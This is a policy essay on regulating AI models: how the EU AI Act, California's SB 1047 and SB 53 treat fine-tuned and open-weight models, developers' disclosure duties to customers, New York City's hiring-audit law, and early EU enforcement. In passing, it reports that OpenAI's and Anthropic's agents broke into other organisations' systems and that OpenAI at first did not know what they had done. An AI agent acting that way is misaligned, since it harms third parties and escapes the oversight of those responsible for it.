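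Lowering the limit would therefore mostly affect the many businesses with legitimate purposes. Williams and colleagues note that Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. If everyone who modified a model had to run safety tests, most would be testing harmless changes, and those without access to the weights might be unable to test properly.

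Williams and colleagues would first require the original developer to add safeguards and restrict some modifications. They would impose duties on modifiers only where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Developers might respond by forbidding useful changes as well as dangerous ones. But a developer that hosts its model can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job, which is easier than tracking down thousands of modifiers.

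The Commission justifies giving duties to those who extensively modify a model partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer of a model with systemic risk should account for smaller, foreseeable changes in its own assessment.

Ansari finds that someone who controls a model's weights can remove safeguards inside the model, but that controls outside it can survive. For example, a hosting company can keep filtering requests and closing suspicious accounts after a customer has fine-tuned a model. These controls offer no protection once the customer runs the model on its own computers.

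### How SB 1047 treated derivatives

California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with modified models more directly. Its final text would have required the original developer to take reasonable care over "covered model derivatives" as well as the model itself. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. A company that used at least that much to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties in the bill.

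The bill counted the removal of safeguards as a "post-training modification". It required developers to describe in detail, in a safety protocol written before training began, how their tests would assess the risks of such modifications. This deals with changes that need little compute better than a compute limit does, because it makes a company with the money and expertise to test a model consider how others might change it. It also demands more of developers of open-weight models, who would have to anticipate changes by strangers.

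The drafting was faulty, however, because the final text counted a smaller fine-tune as a derivative only if it cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, unless it was also combined with other software. That reading would exclude most of the cheap changes the rule seems meant to cover. The developer would still have had to test its own model for the risk of such changes, so the mistake might have mattered less in practice.

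An earlier version of SB 1047 used a relative limit, like the EU's. Under that limit, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the compute used to train the original model. The table applies all three rules to a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Rule | When the modifier takes on a developer's duties | Who is responsible for smaller changes |
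|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, earlier version | Above 7.5 × 10^25 | Original developer |
| SB 1047, final text | From 3 × 10^25, if the cost exceeds $10 million | Original developer, apart from the drafting gap |
| EU guidelines | Above 10^26 | Original developer, by implication, if the model has systemic risk |

The fixed limit in the final text is 10% of this model's training compute. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it would be 1%, so ordinary fine-tuning might reach it. The bill let a state agency change the limit starting in 2027.

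### Choosing a change that the rule does not cover

Any such rule gives companies a reason to prefer changes it does not cover. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. In one of its examples, a company working with a high-risk system might choose prompt-tuning, which adapts a model's input and leaves its parameters alone, because fine-tuning could make the company a provider. The paper cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, which gives companies a financial motive for such choices.

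A company modifying an ordinary general-purpose model has little reason to avoid the one-third rule, since it would have to document only its own changes. The incentive to avoid the rule is much stronger for a model with systemic risk. The company could do so by stopping at 30% of the original compute, or by giving the model new tools instead of more training. If the tools make the model better at hacking, the risk has grown even though the modification used no training compute. SB 1047 would have counted the result as a derivative because the model had been combined with other software.

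Schnurr proposes that guidance for high-risk systems should list the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, including new tools and changes to filters or safety thresholds. A similar list for models would catch some changes that a compute limit misses, but it would be less predictable because companies would have to judge the effect of each change.

### What the EU waives for open models

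Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot prevent any of these changes. The AI Act nevertheless gives developers of many open models lighter duties. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on their models, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of them must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data because, as the Commission explains, publishing weights reveals little about the data behind them.

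To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model for free. The Commission's guidelines make clear that many licences that companies call "open" do not meet this standard:

| Licence terms or conditions | Does the model qualify? |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer | Yes |
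| Modified versions must have the same licence | Yes |
| No use that poses a significant risk to public safety, if the limit is proportionate and non-discriminatory | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Companies above a certain number of users need another licence | No |
| The model is available only on the developer's own website, with advertisements | No |

The developer may verify users' identities for safety reasons if it does not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It generally cannot collect their personal data in exchange for the model, because the Commission treats this as payment.

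Shortly before the Commission published these guidelines, Yew and colleagues warned of "open-washing", in which a company claims the exemption but contributes little that others can use. The guidelines deal with restrictive licences but do less about models that need hardware few companies can afford, or that developers publish without the filters that would make them safe to use.

Developers of models with systemic risk do not get the exemption, however open the licence, because the reasons for it have little to do with whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. Legislators thought that open models encourage research and economic growth, and that publishing the weights and related information provides much of the transparency that documentation is for.

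Some duties for these models nonetheless fit open weights poorly. A provider must reduce systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which in the Commission's view includes its use. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. It must also protect the weights from theft, which is useful only before release. In practice, the developer has to do most of its safety work before publishing the weights.

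### Open release in US law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal FRONTIER Act cover developers based on their compute, revenue or spending. These thresholds don't depend on whether a developer publishes its weights, so an open-weight developer that crosses them has to publish a safety framework like any other covered developer.

Revenue thresholds still favour open developers, because a company that gives its models away may earn very little from them. A well-funded laboratory that publishes all its models could stay below both SB 53's revenue threshold and the FRONTIER Act's revenue minimum for a "large" developer. For such a laboratory, the thresholds would work much like an exemption for open models, though legislators may not have intended one.

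SB 1047 would have been stricter about release. It would have banned releasing a model if the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer planning to publish a model's weights would have had to consider versions without safeguards.

### Should open models have an exemption?

The first argument for an exemption is that open models help competition, because a small firm can build on one without depending on a large developer's prices or permission. Jeremy Howard makes a broader version of this argument when he warns about concentrated power. Williams and colleagues add that the original developer usually lacks the time and specialist knowledge to adapt a model to a field such as medicine, so other people have to do it.

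Open weights also help research and outside scrutiny. A researcher who has the weights can examine the model itself, while a customer of a hosted service sees only what the developer allows. Williams and colleagues think that modifiers who have the weights may also be better able to find and reduce the risks of their changes than those who fine-tune through a programming interface.

Open release does not always increase competition, though. Yew and colleagues point out that a large company can give models away to weaken its rivals, or to get unpaid help improving technology for its own products. An exemption could then reward the dominance it was meant to reduce.

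The case against an exemption is that the developer cannot undo a release. It cannot watch for misuse, close accounts or correct copies on other people's computers. If it discovers a dangerous ability a month later, it can only warn people.

These arguments partly concern different duties. Competition and research are good reasons to spare developers of open models paperwork, especially when anyone can inspect the model. They are much weaker reasons to excuse a developer from testing a highly capable model before release, because the developer cannot withdraw it afterwards. The EU roughly follows this distinction, but it relies mainly on a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to decide which models are capable enough to require testing.

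Before releasing a model, a developer can leave material on dangerous subjects, such as cyberattacks, out of the training data. This should be harder to reverse than teaching the model to refuse requests, because someone modifying the model has to supply the missing knowledge. But anyone who has such material can use the published weights to train the model on it. Programming skill also helps with hacking, and a developer could hardly remove that skill without making the model less useful.

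### When closed models have only a short lead

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. This short gap limits what duties on closed models can achieve. If a law keeps a dangerous ability out of every American product for a year, but a foreign developer publishes a model with the same ability after three months, the law has delayed public access by three months. The delay might be longer if the foreign developer learns partly from the American models that the law holds back. Even a short delay could be valuable if hospitals and software companies used it to repair their systems, which is why Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in evaluation before release. It would do little for organisations that take years to replace old software.

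### Weights published abroad

The text of a national law on models can cover foreign developers. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first uploads the weights to a public repository from which people in the EU can download them. The guidelines treat the developer as the provider, wherever it is based, rather than the website that hosts the file.

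Enforcement is harder. The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and reserves its formal powers for cases where these fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This approach works best with a company that wants to do business in Europe. A foreign laboratory with no European customers or assets can ignore both the discussions and a fine. If its model poses no systemic risk, the open-source exemption also means it does not have to appoint a representative in the EU.

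Under the guidelines, a European company can also become responsible for a foreign developer's model. This happens when the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the places where people may distribute or use the model, and the company builds it into a product and sells it there. The company then becomes the provider of both the model and the product. Regulators can reach this company, but it may be a small firm that knows nothing about the model's training. If the model has systemic risk, the firm would have to assess dangers that the original developer may never have disclosed, so it would usually be more sensible to use another model.

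Rules on modification could extend national law in a similar way. Suppose an American company fine-tunes a Chinese model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Under the FRONTIER Act, the result would be a frontier model, but the bill leaves open whether fine-tuning it makes the American company a frontier developer. If it does, Congress would gain some control over foreign models in American products, and companies that have never trained a large model would take on new duties.

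Congress could also restrict who uses foreign models, for example by keeping Chinese ones out of federal contract work. Such a rule would depend on where a model comes from, but it would apply to the organisations that use it, since Congress cannot stop a company from publishing weights in China. The government could enforce the rule against contractors by inspecting their records and cancelling their contracts. If the best open model available was Chinese, contractors would have to use a weaker model or pay for a closed one. The rule would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded the Chinese model from using it.

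## What developers must tell the companies that use their models

A contractor can obey a ban on Chinese models by checking where its model comes from, but most rules on use require more. A software firm that must show that its recruitment tool is accurate and fair needs facts about the underlying model that often only the developer has. A legislature that regulates only uses may therefore still need to make developers pass these facts on. People who favour wider duties on developers also want them to do this, because finding a flaw does little good if the companies building on the model never hear of it.

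### Engler's proposal to hand over the model

In 2022 the Council of the EU wanted general-purpose models to meet standards for risk management, data and accuracy. Engler (2022) objected in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that a developer can improve a model in general but cannot guarantee that it will be effective and unbiased in every product. Companies might use the same language model to search legal documents, grade essays or write advertisements.

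Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, proposed requiring any developer that sells a model for a high-risk use, such as hiring, to give the buyer the model itself and documentation of its data and training. The buyer could then design its own tests, use other models to attack it, or remove parts of it. A customer that uses the model through a programming interface can do much less, and thorough routine testing is expensive because developers charge by the amount of data. Under the proposal, a buyer that had both the model and its documentation would be fully responsible for the product.

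The point about testing is still valid, but the remedy is now much harder to defend. The largest models need hardware that few recruitment firms could afford, and each copy handed over increases the risk of theft. A buyer with a copy would also still depend on the developer's documents to learn about the data the model was trained on. Engler conceded that the proposal would probably make misuse, such as fake pornography, slightly worse.

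### What customers receive and what only regulators see

In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documentation, one for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system and one for the AI Office and national authorities if they ask for it. The Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the companies' set, and the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* describes some of the items in the regulators' set.

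| Information | Customers | Regulators, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and instructions for building the model into a product | Yes | Yes |
| Type and source of the data, and how the developer selected it | Yes | Yes |
| Training and testing process, evaluation results | Not on the minimum list | Yes |
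| Training compute, training time, energy use | Not on the minimum list | Yes |

The documentation for customers must also give them a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. This requirement is broader than the list, but it still lets the developer protect trade secrets. If a software firm argued that it needed the results of the developer's bias tests, and the developer replied that they were confidential, Article 53 would not settle the dispute.

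The list of what developers must tell customers omits training compute, which is odd because a customer planning a large modification may need that figure to apply the Commission's one-third rule.

Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which combines both sets of documentation in one form. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) marks each item on the form as intended for customers, the AI Office or national authorities. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, developers that sign the Code document each version of a model and keep the documentation for ten years. They also publish contact details for customers who want more information. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* says a developer has at most 14 days to answer a customer's request for information about the model's capabilities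 and limitations, subject to confidentiality.

The AI Office can also ask the developer for information to check a high-risk system that another company built on the model. Officials could therefore learn of a flaw from the developer's evaluations while the company responsible for the system knows nothing about it. Confidentiality rules would limit what the officials could tell that company.

### What the maker of a recruitment tool has to prove

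*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) goes through the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and identifies the facts that suppliers may need to share. It belongs to the same company-supported series as Schnurr's work on modified systems. The table shows these facts next to the customers' minimum list.

| What the software firm must show | What the minimum list provides | What the developer may also know |
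|---|---|---|
| The data are representative, and someone has checked them for bias and gaps | Type, source and selection of the data | Composition of the data, known gaps, results of bias tests |
| The tool is accurate enough, including for particular groups | Intended tasks | Error rates, how they vary and what makes them worse |
| The firm has identified and reduced risks to health, safety and rights | Acceptable uses | Risks the developer found and what it did about them |
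| The tool withstands faults and attacks | Nothing specific | Known weaknesses and available corrections |
| The firm can monitor the tool after sale | Nothing specific | Planned changes, incidents in other products, logs on the developer's servers |

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) is more optimistic, concluding that companies building on a model will receive what they need. It compares the required documentation to a standard model card, which includes a model's performance for different groups and its known failures. But Annex XII does not list any test results, including performance for different groups.

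The software firm can get some of the missing information itself. Schnurr accepts that a company can in principle test the performance of its finished system without its suppliers. The firm could, for example, submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break and compare the scores. This test would reveal a difference in scores but not its cause, and the firm will test only for problems it has thought of. Testing also wouldn't reveal that the developer plans to replace the model next month. Schnurr therefore proposes a sensible minimum requirement that suppliers provide whatever their customers need to comply and cannot reasonably find out for themselves.

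The written agreements under Article 25(4) could secure this information for recruitment tools from December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models must make these agreements even if they release their models under an open-source licence, although Article 53 exempts many such models from the duty to give customers documentation. Read literally, these rules may require a developer that publishes its weights to make a written agreement with a firm it has never dealt with that downloads the model to build a recruitment tool, even if the developer owes ordinary customers no documents. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the firm concerning the high-risk system. This would exempt the open-weight developer, but the firm would have to investigate the free model alone.

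The employer is one step further from the model's developer and relies on the software firm's instructions for use. Colorado's new act usually regulates only this second step, between the software firm and the employer.

### Comparison with safety data sheets for chemicals

Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, the supplier of a hazardous chemical must give its business customers a free safety data sheet. The sheet has 16 standard headings, including hazards, storage, protective equipment and first aid. For many hazardous substances that a company makes or imports at ten tonnes or more a year, the supplier must also attach exposure scenarios, which describe the conditions that make each use safe. A scenario for cleaning metal parts with a solvent, for instance, might specify gloves, a ventilation rate and no more than four hours' work a day. The customer can check its workshop against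 these conditions, or ask the supplier to assess a use that the sheet leaves out.

Annex XII resembles the first part of a data sheet, which identifies the product and its intended uses. It has no equivalent of the exposure scenario, which sets out the conditions of safe use. For a recruitment tool, those conditions might include the languages and kinds of job for which the model's rankings are reliable, and the checks a recruiter should make before rejecting anyone.

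A developer could hardly write such conditions for everything its model can do. For recruitment alone, ten kinds of job, five languages and four cut-offs make 200 combinations to test. Unlike a solvent's toxicity, a model's error rate also depends on the prompt, the applicants and the cut-off, and the developer may never see any of these.

A developer has less excuse for not providing information about uses it promotes. If it advertises a model to recruitment firms, it can test the model on recruitment tasks and publish the conditions under which the results hold. It can also describe failures that occur across many uses, such as inventing facts.

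### What developers disclose in practice

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources behind a company's main model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use and effects (the "downstream" indicators). Seven companies submitted reports. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information, with help from an AI agent that found some material they had missed. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then dispute the results.

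Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The decline may partly reflect a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made some of the others stricter. Companies also cooperated less, with only 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

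Companies scored highest on the downstream items, averaging 17.8 out of 36. Every company disclosed which uses it permits and prohibits, but they disclosed much less about what customers actually do, with average scores of 25% on usage data and 29% on impact.

The companies scored lower on the other two groups of indicators, which cover much of what the software firm needs. They averaged 15% for disclosing the properties of their training data. Only four tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release, and only three disclosed how well their safeguards worked. All 13 published a change log, but six published no system for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it harder for customers to be sure which version they are using.

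The index measures what companies publish, so it may miss information they give customers in confidence. The researchers gathered most of their information before the EU's duties began in August 2025. Seven of the companies had signed the Code of Practice in full by the time the index appeared, but Wan and colleagues think the Code came too late to affect the scores.

Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers. This gives some support to the view that customers can get information without a law, since business customers have more reason to ask for it. But Amazon, which also sells mainly to businesses, scored only 39, while OpenAI scored 35, Google 41 and Anthropic 46. A software firm that wants to use one of these companies' models cannot learn more about that model by switching to IBM's.

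### When the supplier has a supplier

A software firm might build its recruitment tool on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI. The firm has a contract with Microsoft but may have no dealings with OpenAI. Taken literally, Article 25(4) requires the firm to have a separate agreement with each supplier, even one it cannot identify. Schnurr recommends using the existing contracts instead, so that OpenAI informs Microsoft and Microsoft informs the firm.

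This would require fewer agreements, but Article 25(4) doesn't expressly entitle Microsoft to demand the information from OpenAI. Microsoft can probably get it by negotiating, but a small company in the same position might not. Each company in the chain could also delay the information or leave something out.

AI agents make the problem harder because they can choose outside services while running. If an agent looks up applicants with a search engine, the results may change the ranking without the search company knowing it contributed to a hiring decision. The firm can hardly sign an agreement with every service an agent might choose. Schnurr's limit to direct contracts would excuse the search company, which seems fair, but the firm would remain responsible for the ranking.

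### Trade secrets, security and paperwork

Developers worry that their documents will reveal trade secrets. This is a good reason to withhold a model's weights or the exact mix of its training data, but not the results of a bias test, which would help a rival very little in building a similar model. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, so extensive disclosure is possible. But that model cost an estimated $10 million, and its secrets are probably worth less than a frontier model's.

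Schnurr would have developers disclose information in different ways depending on how sensitive it is. They would publish general facts, share performance data with customers under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted third party. For that material, customers would learn that an expert was satisfied, but not why. Schnurr also notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for informing a regulator instead of the customer.

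Security is a stronger reason for secrecy when a document describes an unfixed weakness, because attackers could exploit it. Developers can still share the document confidentially. General descriptions seem to carry little risk. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their weights. Anthropic and Google had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

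Paperwork can burden both developers and their customers. If 5,000 customers each send a developer 20 questions, the developer has to answer 100,000, so publishing answers to common questions makes sense. Schnurr would let suppliers decline requests unrelated to a specific legal duty, and would allow broader requests about components with more influence on the system's risks.

Customers may also file the documents without reading them. The software firm has some reason to read them, since it needs the information for its own risk assessment. An employer has less reason, and one page on when to distrust the rankings would probably help it more than the developer's full documentation.

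### Test access, notice of changes and standard contracts

Even a customer that reads everything the developer discloses will have questions the developer never investigated, and access for testing lets the customer look for the answers. The Digital Omnibus gives such access to some companies that turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one, but a firm that builds on a model rather than an existing system has to negotiate access under Article 25(4). A developer could let the firm run 100,000 test CVs free of charge on a fixed version of the model. This would achieve part of what Engler wanted without giving the firm a copy of the model.

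Test results can become outdated as soon as the developer changes the model. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects 10% of qualified applicants with a career break. On 1 April the developer updates the model and the rate rises to 16%. If 2,000 such people apply each month and the firm next tests the tool at the end of June, the tool will by then have rejected 360 more of them than it would have without the update. If the firm had known about the update in advance, it could have tested the new version first or kept the old one.

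Schnurr wants suppliers to announce such changes unprompted, since customers cannot ask about a change they don't know is coming. Chemical suppliers already have a similar duty. When they learn of a new hazard, they must send a revised data sheet to everyone they supplied in the previous 12 months. Schnurr also wants firms that discover a flaw to be able to alert the developer, who could then warn its other customers.

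A small firm may not have the bargaining power to obtain any of these terms. Article 25 of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, allows the AI Office to publish template contract terms, which would at least save the firm from drafting its own. Schnurr suggests that the templates specify what information each legal duty requires and how the supplier should share it, and that the contracts themselves cover what happens if a supplier cannot or will not help. But the templates would be voluntary, so a large developer could refuse them. Legislators could make a few terms compulsory, such as 30 days' notice before replacing a model, with an exception for urgent safety corrections.

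## Which rules regulators can administer

Compulsory contract terms would protect a small software firm only if someone enforced them. Whether a regulator can enforce a rule depends on how many companies the rule covers, whether the regulator can find them, what expertise it needs, how much compliance costs, and whether anyone detects breaches. Rules on uses have done badly on several of these tests, partly because of how legislators wrote them. The EU began enforcing its rules on models only in August 2026.

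### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Since July 2023, it has required them to have an independent auditor check the software every year for racial and gender bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The auditor reports an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84.

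*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students, acting as job seekers, looked for these documents at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count that found 19 published audits in the first six months.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers an employer only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It may therefore cover only one of two employers that use the same tool. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it and does not have to report its decision.

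An employer covered by the law also has a reason not to publish an audit. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, but a published audit showing a low ratio could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below that level is grounds for suspecting discrimination. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

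The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the agency.

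All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the review could not have found an employer that wrongly published nothing. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on such audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency made little use of the city's technology experts. The agency cited limited resources and accepted most of the recommendations, but refused to look for violations that no one had complained about. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows such investigations but the agency rarely conducts them.

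Much of this failure was avoidable. The city could have required every large employer to declare whether it uses such software, so that saying nothing would be a breach, and it could have put competent staff on the complaint line. It is harder to find out how much weight recruiters give to a score, because they decide this in thousands of separate offices, where applicants cannot see it. Any rule that depends on how employers use a tool has this problem.

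A legislature can reduce the problem by also putting duties on the vendor, as the EU does. One vendor may supply hundreds of employers, and a regulator can ask it for its customer list. New York City had little power over vendors based elsewhere, so a state or national law could do better while still regulating uses.

### The breadth of Texas's HB 1709

Texas's HB 1709 would have covered far more activity than New York's law and required risk management plans as well as impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have covered not only the employer that advertised a vacancy on social media but also one that used a language model to help write the job description.

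Legislators could have fixed this by regulating only software that ranks or rejects applicants. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that assessments could be reasonable when a bank or insurer uses AI to decide on loans or claims. HB 1709's breadth is therefore more a fault of that bill than of rules on uses, although Ball and Ramakrishnan report that legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed the same basic framework.

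Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objections would apply even to a narrower bill. They argue that deployers would have to answer technical questions that expert researchers might struggle with, and that companies would probably leave decisions about AI to senior managers. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that general-purpose technologies bring the greatest benefits when many people are free to experiment with them. A vendor could answer some of the technical questions for its customers, but each employer would still have to assess its own use.

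A rule on frontier developers would cover five to ten American firms, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count. The EU's rules on models cover more companies, but still far fewer than a rule for every employer that ranks applicants with software would.

### What compliance costs

When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000. Checking compliance would cost the provider another €3,000 to €7,500. The Commission also estimated that human oversight, where appropriate, would cost each user of such a system €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

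On these figures, the software firm in the recruitment example would pay between €9,000 and €14,500. If it had 200 customers, they would together pay €1 million to €1.6 million a year. Employers would therefore bear most of the cost because there are so many of them. However, a careful employer would presumably pay someone to check the rankings anyway.

The Commission's estimate may be too low for a small firm. Yew and colleagues cited figures as high as €400,000. Most of the difference could come from the quality management system that the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. A study for the Commission had estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000, an expense that a company with an existing system avoids.

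Frontier developers can bear such costs more easily. A €1 million safety assessment would add only 1% to the cost of a model that took €100 million to train. The same assessment could ruin a company with a cheaper model, so this advantage depends on a high threshold.

### Late standards and absent authorities

A technical standard turns a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into tests that a company can carry out. Companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still under development, according to European Parliament Research.

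The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. National governments were also late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervision.

Any law that regulates medical devices, exam marking and recruitment together was likely to face some delay, because a good test for one may be useless for another. But legislators also set the dates when the duties would take effect before anyone had written the standards. They could have started each set of duties a fixed period after its standards appeared, or begun with a few uses.

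Rules on models have not solved this problem either. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It relies instead on the voluntary Code of Practice, which does not create the same presumption of conformity. Relying on the code allowed enforcement to start on time, but it leaves developers less certain of what they must do to comply.

National authorities will also have to find the deployers. The EU will help by requiring certain deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights and notify the authority of the results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). With honest deployers, this would avoid New York's problem, but a company that wrongly thinks it is exempt will still send nothing.

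### The AI Office's first four months

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model developers, evaluate their models, order corrections and restrict access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models and others copyright, especially at companies that had not published a summary of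 their training data.

The office then focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Uuk describes later questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

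The AI Office easily found these companies and questioned more than 30 of them within a month of gaining its powers. New York's agency reviewed about as many in two years. Applying the Act is harder than asking questions. Lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing, because it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The doubt comes from the Act's wording, and legislators could remove it by expressly covering internal use, as California's SB 53 does.

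California sued over the July break-in under general laws, not SB 53, so even if the state wins, the case might show little about how well SB 53 works.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. These companies can notice a breach more easily than job applicants can, because a software firm knows whether it has received the documentation it is owed. But it may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

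### American releases without published criteria

The US executive branch has found the companies even more easily, as it showed when it intervened in Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases in mid-2026. ARI complains that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

A developer cannot prepare for a test that nobody has described, but this is a failure to write a rule, not an argument against rules on models in general. In ARI's proposal, officials could order an immediate halt in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. To grant the extension, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

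Congress could also create a permanent regulator. A Senate bill from September 2026 would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Published criteria would still be hard to write. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that drug regulators can rely on established science to decide which risks to test for and how, but tests of AI models are largely improvised and keep changing.

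### Reliance on developers' own tests

Regulators can test a car's safety by buying one and crashing it. They can also test a hosted model by sending it questions, but Hadfield notes that they may not be able to tell which filters affected the answers or whether the company has since changed the model. Most of what governments know about frontier models is what developers have chosen to disclose.

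This dependence makes the AI Office's task harder than its powers suggest. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three advocacy groups object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. In July, OpenAI did not at first know what its agents had done, so even an honest declaration at that point would have left out the attack.

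Ball and Ramakrishnan think society will have to rely on developers' own research for the foreseeable future, even under strict regulation. They are probably right about research to discover new dangers, which requires access to models in training. But a regulator with full access could check for known dangers itself, for example by repeating a developer's hacking test. That would require only a few good specialists for each developer, while checking thousands of deployers would require many inspectors with ordinary training.

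ARI expects the government to struggle more with the volume of work than with a lack of skill. Under its proposal, officials would examine every developer at first. If enough qualified private examiners emerged, each developer would choose one for each kind of risk, and later the government would assign a second. Officials would always do some examinations themselves so that they could check the private examiners' work. New York's experience supports this precaution, since the problems state auditors identified there included doubts about whether private bias auditors were independent.

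### Registering models and agents

Hadfield and two co-authors proposed in 2023 that developers register their most advanced models before deploying them in a country. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much compute and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker is allowed to work. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could quickly stop lawful sales by suspending the registration.

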